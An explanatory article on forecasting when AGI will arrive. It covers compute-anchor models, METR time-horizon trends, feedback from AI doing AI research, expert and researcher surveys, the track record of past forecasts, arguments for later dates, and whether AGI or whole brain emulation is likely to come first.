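| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | about 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems over about a billion years | about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

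Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. The neural network estimates vary so much because one training example might involve anywhere from a second to several months of thought.

Suppose a company can afford 10²⁷ FLOP today and needs 10³⁰. Cotra assumed, roughly, that hardware prices and the computation needed would each halve every two and a half years, while budgets doubled every two years. Together, these trends shrink the ratio of needed to affordable computation about 2.5-fold a year, so the company would close the thousandfold gap in 7.7 years. If it needed the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP, it would take 36 years.

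Algorithms have probably improved faster than the 1.3-fold a year in the example. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 1.9-fold a year, which shortens the 7.7 years to 5.5. However, the largest models in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of a 10²⁷ FLOP run, so the rate for the biggest systems could be quite different.

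The anchors are the weakest part of the method. At Cotra's growth rates, choosing the evolution anchor over the lifetime anchor moves the date by 43 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that computers use computation so differently from brains and evolution that the biological totals are nearly useless for forecasting, and the 43-year range supports his objection. In 2022, Cotra shortened her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. Forecasters have since relied more on measurements of what AI can do.

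### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI attempts each task six times.
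3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time *t* that the task takes a person.
4. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A 40-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for 40 hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

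The length of these tasks has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have horizons of about a working week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

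To turn this into a date, forecasters use

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target / current)

If the current horizon is 40 hours, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. The table shows the results of counting from November 2026 with the newest doubling time and with the original one of about seven months.

| Target | Doublings | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
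|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (160 hours) | 2.0 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

Because the horizon grows exponentially, even a large error in its current value moves the forecast date relatively little. In METR's original results, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would therefore add 2.3 doublings, delaying every date in the table by about eight months at the faster rate or 16 at the slower one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3,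 but that would shift the dates by only about four months at the faster rate.

Even an 80% success rate is low for a worker whose mistakes are expensive. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, but nobody has measured this.

### Long tasks and messy tasks

METR had few long tasks until recently. The suite it used from January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In March, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the fastest rate. METR later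 warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's newer suite should help, but many of its longest tasks also have estimated times.

In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought over 100 hours was more likely. The November figure was about 40 hours, higher than her first forecast and lower than her second.

A tenfold increase in task length can represent different amounts of improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The trend among recent models is therefore more useful for forecasting than the part of the trend that crosses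 the 2-to-30-minute range.

A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in a standard benchmark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Some of METR's newer tasks need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful.

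In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half, which is a tolerable error in an AGI forecast. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If this continues, the lag will grow, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast dates will not correct them.

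The weakest assumption is the target, a year-long horizon. Cotra doubts that this is even a meaningful idea, because people nearly always divide a year's work into smaller pieces. If agents could divide projects as well as people do, a horizon of 80 hours might be enough for software projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since planning the pieces well can take months. Forecasters can use the formula to estimate when AI will reach a year-long horizon in software, but not to show that an AI with that horizon could do the rest of people's cognitive work.

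### When AI does the research

The two previous methods extend a past trend. Models of research automation instead let the trend change as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy combined this feedback with an estimate of training requirements like Cotra's. His model tracks "effective" computation, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic progress:

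1. Companies spend money on chips and research, so effective computation grows.
2. AI trained with more effective computation can do a larger share of cognitive tasks.
3. Some of those tasks are in hardware and software research, so both improve faster.
4. Effective computation then grows faster, and AI reaches the next share of tasks sooner.

The result depends heavily on how much more computation it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than to automate the first 20%. If the gap is small, the period between noticeably useful AI and AGI is short.

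Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on what Davidson and others call *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do on the same chips, then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 1.2, the next takes about 5.3 months, and ten doublings take about three years instead of the five they would take at a constant pace. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and ten take almost 27 years. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so it is unclear whether software progress alone would accelerate or slow down. The calculation also assumes that researchers' time is the only constraint. If research needs experiments on scarce chips,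 doubling the number of AI researchers will not double progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the path to AGI in stages. The first is the "Automated Coder", which AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group originally dated this from METR's time horizons. Its forecasters couldn't agree on what horizon an Automated Coder needs, so they now rely more on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so a simple version of their model has the excess over 1 grow exponentially:

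date = start + doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 21 months. The current uplift is the weakest input. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in a survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR has measured uplifts as low as 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, though it thought the figure was too low because of its volunteers. An uplift of 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months.

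An Automated Coder is also not an AGI, so the full model has to estimate how quickly AI will acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, and how long companies will need to retrain their systems with new methods. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa reduced the model to eight parameters. In his version, AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

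METR spent part of autumn 2026 studying the acceleration of AI R&D inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

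A competing explanation is a change in training methods. Around 2024, AI companies began training "reasoning" models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated at about that time on three of four measures. The commentator nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled then, while Anthropic's rose by a similar amount only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit later. If so, extrapolating its recent acceleration would give dates that are too early.

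OpenAI provided another kind of evidence in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For *N* pieces of text, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(each piece, given the text before it)

Loss would be zero if a model gave every correct piece of text a probability of 1. In METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws instead predict that each tenfold increase in computation will bring a smaller improvement than the last, because it normally removes a fixed fraction of the remaining avoidable loss.

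The recent break in the loss curve probably reflects real progress, but it is weak evidence that AI caused that progress. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the recent fall looks steep partly because OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. He also reports a concern that a change in how the models divide up text may have distorted the curve. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. That would bend the curve sharply without any help from AI, and the fast rate would not last.

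Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The main capability indices do not show the 2026 break. METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and capability measures is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

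Even if AI has caused much of the recent speed-up, it may not be able to take over research completely. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. That fits with the models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR.

AI can still speed up research a lot without having the important ideas. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work, probably including much of the part that requires judgement. Forecasters who extrapolate from the present acceleration assume that this part will not be much harder to automate than the work automated before it.

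### What has to keep growing

All three methods also assume that companies will keep getting more of the resources that AI development uses. For example, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be a few hundred times the size of the largest known runs. An H100 chip working at 40% of its tensor-core speed does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 29 million H100s, nearly three-quarters of the 40 million H100-equivalents forecast to exist at the end of 2026.

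Those chips would draw 40 gigawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that all the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, which makes such a run more plausible. Sevilla and colleagues, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. After that, computation could grow only as fast as people build power stations and chip factories, though better algorithms might compensate for the slower growth.

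Budgets can't keep growing at this rate either. A $10 billion training budget that grows 2.5-fold a year would reach about $1 trillion in five years, nearly 1% of the world's annual output. Investors have reason to continue for now, since Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, although the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect that growth to slow. In Cotra's formula, a constant budget would lengthen the earlier 7.7-year wait to 12.5 years.

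The supply of human writing is limited too. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that developers will use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Patel and Han attribute much of past progress to better data collection and filtering, which makes this limit less worrying. Reinforcement learning also helps by letting models produce their own practice material, but this works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

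Experiments may become the main limit on progress as AI takes over other research work. Testing a training method requires training a model, which uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. That finding covers only the present, and much of the evidence for it is secret.

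### Adding a deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who expects governments or companies to slow it down has to change the inputs. A complete halt delays the date by the length of the halt, while a partial slowdown lengthens the doubling time for as long as it lasts. If a treaty doubled the 3.6-month doubling time for two years, AI's time horizon would double 3.3 times in that period instead of 6.7, and a year-long horizon would arrive about 12 months late.

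The delay depends on what the agreement restricts. Pachocki suggests that companies commit not to pass agreed levels of pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures of this kind in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but warns that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. As Lorica notes, companies could respond to a limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning. They could also use the delay to find better ways to train models. In a forecasting model, a limit on loss would therefore slow one source of progress while the others continued, and abilities could jump when the limit ended. A limit on chips would be harder to get around because pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments all need chips, so it would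 slow all three.

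## What dates do experts expect for AGI, and how far can they be trusted?

Experts' dates for AGI range from 2027 to the second half of this century. The earliest come from people who run AI companies or follow them closely, several of whom revised their dates in autumn 2026. The later dates come from larger panels and surveys, which polled people before then.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote in November that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also forecast a broader milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, employs top forecasters from an older team called Samotsvety. Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

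The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also polls superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

| Forecaster | Asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the world's best human ones | Probably 2027 |
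| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | Over 50% chance before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
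| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens this century |

### Why the dates are decades apart

The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that condition, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which moves the date for even odds to around 2057.

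Different definitions explain some of the gap. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match ordinary people at ordinary tasks. The panel's AGI has to outperform professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years.

But differing definitions can't explain the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. An AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also have the abilities the panel's definition requires. Yet Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give this harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel gives its easier one about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel also requires AGI to be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, which might add a few years but probably not twenty.

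The panel answered half a year before the autumn's news. If its experts have since moved their date three years earlier, as Sentinel did, they now expect AGI in 2047. That change cut Sentinel's remaining wait by about two-thirds, and if the experts cut theirs by the same proportion, they now expect AGI in about 2035. The smaller change seems more likely, because the experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose only 0.2 on a ten-level scale between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

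The panel's date may also be later because of how the question was worded. The institute asked when most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, and people can argue about that long after a system can do the work. The institute previously had to correct the report described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* because it had presented forecasts of what panellists would say as plain probabilities.

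Most of the remaining gap is real disagreement. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research and then quickly learn to do everything else. Their methods give dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods use figures from one company, Anthropic. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic influenced their forecast the most.

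Their forecasts have also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now infer from METR's report. Either the model was badly overconfident or the new estimate is too high.

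Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are now overreacting. He adds that when progress is exponential, small differences in acceleration can change the predicted date a lot.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording of a question can matter. AI Impacts, a research project, polls people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of its autumn 2023 survey, which received 2,778 replies from people who had published at six of these venues.

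AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The table gives the years by which each had a 50% chance of happening, based on the combined answers.

| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
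| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the date researchers gave for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. It should have been the same or earlier, because occupations consist of tasks. One possible reason for the gap is that the researchers asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to go. Picturing a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may lead people to give a later date than thinking about tasks in general. Whatever the reason, most of these researchers can't have had a settled date in mind.

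Researchers also gave only three points each, such as the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). For example, if three people put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the combined forecast is 40% using the mean and 20% using the median.

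The changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because the wording stayed the same. In 2016, researchers expected to wait 45 years for machines that could do every task, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). By 2023, the expected wait was 24 years. Nearly all of the change in the expected date came between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT was released. But AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from six venues in 2023, up from two, so some of the change may come from asking different people.

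AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and summarised their views in the title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Even that survey predates the AI results of 2025 and 2026.

### Who makes the forecasts

An earlier survey shows how forecasts can vary with the experts chosen. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported polling four groups in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. Conference attendees presumably already think AGI is worth working on.

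*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a similar divide among 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know more. But they also work among people who believe in rapid progress, and many own shares that would gain from it.

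Company leaders have an even clearer interest, because the prospect of AGI attracts investors and staff. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, *AI 2027*, 2025). People outside the companies can have motives too. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down, and an early date makes their case more urgent.

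Surveys also have low response rates. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. That is higher than the 4% for another large survey, but people with strong views about AGI may have been more likely to take part.

It therefore helps to follow the same people over time, since an average can change when different people join, even if nobody has changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters for this reason. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Forecasters who revise in both directions are at least responding to evidence, but such large changes also show how little the evidence narrows down the date.

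### How past forecasts have done

The most famous early forecasts of AGI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors, whether writing in the 1960s or the 2000s, expected it in 15 to 25 years. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts. A date 20 years away is convenient because it is close enough to be exciting but too far off to be checked soon.

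Today's short forecasts don't fit this pattern, because anyone who says 2027 or 2028 will soon be proved right or wrong. The panel's date, 24 years ahead, does fit it, as did the 2023 survey's date for all tasks. That is a reason to doubt that much calculation went into either date, though it isn't evidence that either is wrong. Legg is unusual because he has kept close to the date he gave in 2011, when he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI in about 2028.

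Recent forecasts of specific achievements are easier to check. The writer Benjamin Todd scores many of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
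| 32% on FrontierMath (Todd, August 2025) | End of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd, August 2025) | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success (expert panel, spring 2026) | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI writes 90% of code (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | 2025 | Not by then |
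| AI smarter than any human (Elon Musk) | End of 2025 | Not by then |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd found that only company leaders were usually too optimistic, and not by much, since what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

The last two rows come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where forecasts look much less accurate. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September came true, which was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. Todd's examples are selective too, since they come mostly from tests and company revenue, where AI has done well.

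Careful forecasters have also expected progress too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt recalls finding it plausible that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. It did not, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours by the following March, so the fast scenario was only months late.

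*AI 2027* was a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the forecast pace in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario was too fast, but much closer than most forecasts made at the time. It also presented 2027 as only the most likely year, and the median dates of the forecasters who wrote it were later.

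Even forecasters with excellent records have changed their minds. In 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%, with individual answers from 10% to 70%. Sentinel, which draws on the same team, now expects superhuman AI in about 2028.

The record supports moving the panel's date earlier. The panel's median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. METR's best models now have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and if the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of that, they have already reached eight hours. The record gives less support to a date as early as 2027, because nobody has yet correctly forecast AGI, and predicting test scores correctly doesn't show that a forecaster can predict AGI. Forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

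### The case for later dates

People who expect AGI later can accept all of this year's results in mathematics and software. They argue that the remaining obstacles, including reliability, are of a different kind. In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly altered questions, the average fell to 86%.

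An employee who sometimes fails at easy tasks needs constant checking, which can cost more than the employee saves. But the researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Nearly three-quarters of the errors were in visual perception, which matters less in programming than in architecture.

Models can also catch many of their own mistakes. If a week-long task had 200 steps and a model got each one right 97% of the time without ever correcting an error, it would finish the task about once in 440 attempts. But the best models finish about half of METR's week-long tasks. This is good evidence that small errors don't make long projects impossible, although a 50% success rate is far too low for most jobs.

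Another obstacle is that language models learn little on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, learn from their failures and improve over months. A language model starts each new task with little more than its training and any notes it has. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then sending them away and giving the next student written instructions.

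Patel thought AI would learn on the job as well as a person by about 2032. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, so even a leading proponent of the objection that AI learns poorly on the job no longer treats it as a reason to expect decades of delay. AI companies could also compensate for this weakness by retraining models often or giving them better notes. But nobody has shown a model that improves over six months in an ordinary job as a good new employee would, and METR's week-long tasks are too short to test this.

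Some things can only be learned slowly, through physical experiments and observation. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, however quickly she thinks. This matters a great deal for when AI might cure diseases, but less for when AGI arrives, because a machine can equal a human biologist without making cells grow faster. It could still delay AGI if the machine needed years of laboratory experience to acquire a biologist's judgement.

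*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the broadest case for slow change. It distinguishes new AI methods from the products built with them and the adoption of those products. The later stages take time because organisations have to change how they work, and because safety rules slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it.

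This is mostly an argument about AI's effects, so it doesn't contradict an early date for AGI. A system could meet the panel's definition even if most offices didn't use it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption can hold back AI's abilities, because developers learn what goes wrong only by using a system in the real world. Developers of self-driving cars had to gather experience on the road over many years, and they could not safely speed this up by putting unproven cars everywhere at once.

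The evidence on adoption is mixed. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share. AI companies can adopt their own tools much faster than a hospital can, and the AI Futures Project's forecast at first requires fast adoption only within those companies.

The results in mathematics do refute one argument for late dates, that AI can only rearrange what people already know and would need decades to make original discoveries. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. But in mathematics and much of software engineering, software can check the answers, and a model can fail thousands of times with little harm. By contrast, a manager deciding whom to promote may not learn for years whether she chose well, and she can't try again.

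## Which is likely to come first, and would one speed up the other?

AGI will very probably come before the first human emulation. Most forecasts put AGI before or around 2050, whereas Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s and the median neuroscientist's estimate is 2125. An emulated human who could learn would also count as an AGI, so the question is whether people reach AGI by another route first. If they do, AGI could shorten the remaining work on emulation from decades to a few years, though it would also remove much of the reason to fund that work. Emulation research would probably do little to speed up AGI.

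### The older case for emulation first

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers the possibility that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks people will ever face. Computers would then match the brain's computing power well before anyone could program them to think like a human. Copying a brain would avoid this problem. Hanson compares it to porting software to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works, provided she understands the language it is written in. In a brain, the "language" is how each small part, such as a synapse or a cell, responds to its inputs.

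Sandberg and Bostrom assumed in 2008 that emulation doesn't require a theory of how the whole brain thinks. They also thought emulation had a well-defined goal, while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

In *The Age of Em*, a talk on the subject of his 2016 book, Hanson said he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time. They typically said 5–10% of the way to human abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. By this rough measure, reaching human abilities would take 200 to 400 years in total, so emulation could develop very slowly and still come first.

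Hanson compared writing human-level software with copying it from a brain. AI companies found a third approach, training large neural networks on data. Their engineers cannot explain how a trained network does most of what it does, so they too have managed without a theory of intelligence, and emulation has lost its main advantage. AI researchers also now have rough measures of progress, such as METR's time horizons.

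Porting a brain has meanwhile turned out to be harder than the analogy suggests, because neuroscientists have good equations for spikes but not for learning. Hanson's argument was conditional on AI being hard. All this makes that premise look unlikely, but it doesn't refute his reasoning.

### From AGI to a human emulation

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long emulation would take if superintelligent AI already existed. Such an AI would take over most of the desk work. Experts spent about 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Software could do this work, and the chip time for tracing every neuron might cost only about $600,000. The laboratory work would remain, and most of it has to be done in sequence.

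| Step | Time | What sets the pace | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish take 1–3 months to mature | Good molecular simulations |
| Emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning, then watching how the emulation behaves | More microscopes, fewer failed attempts |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Imaging, after chemical treatment | More microscopes and workers |

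The essay's most optimistic total is roughly six months, but its steps add up to 7 to 20 months. Even seven months would require about $10 billion of equipment and success on the first attempt.

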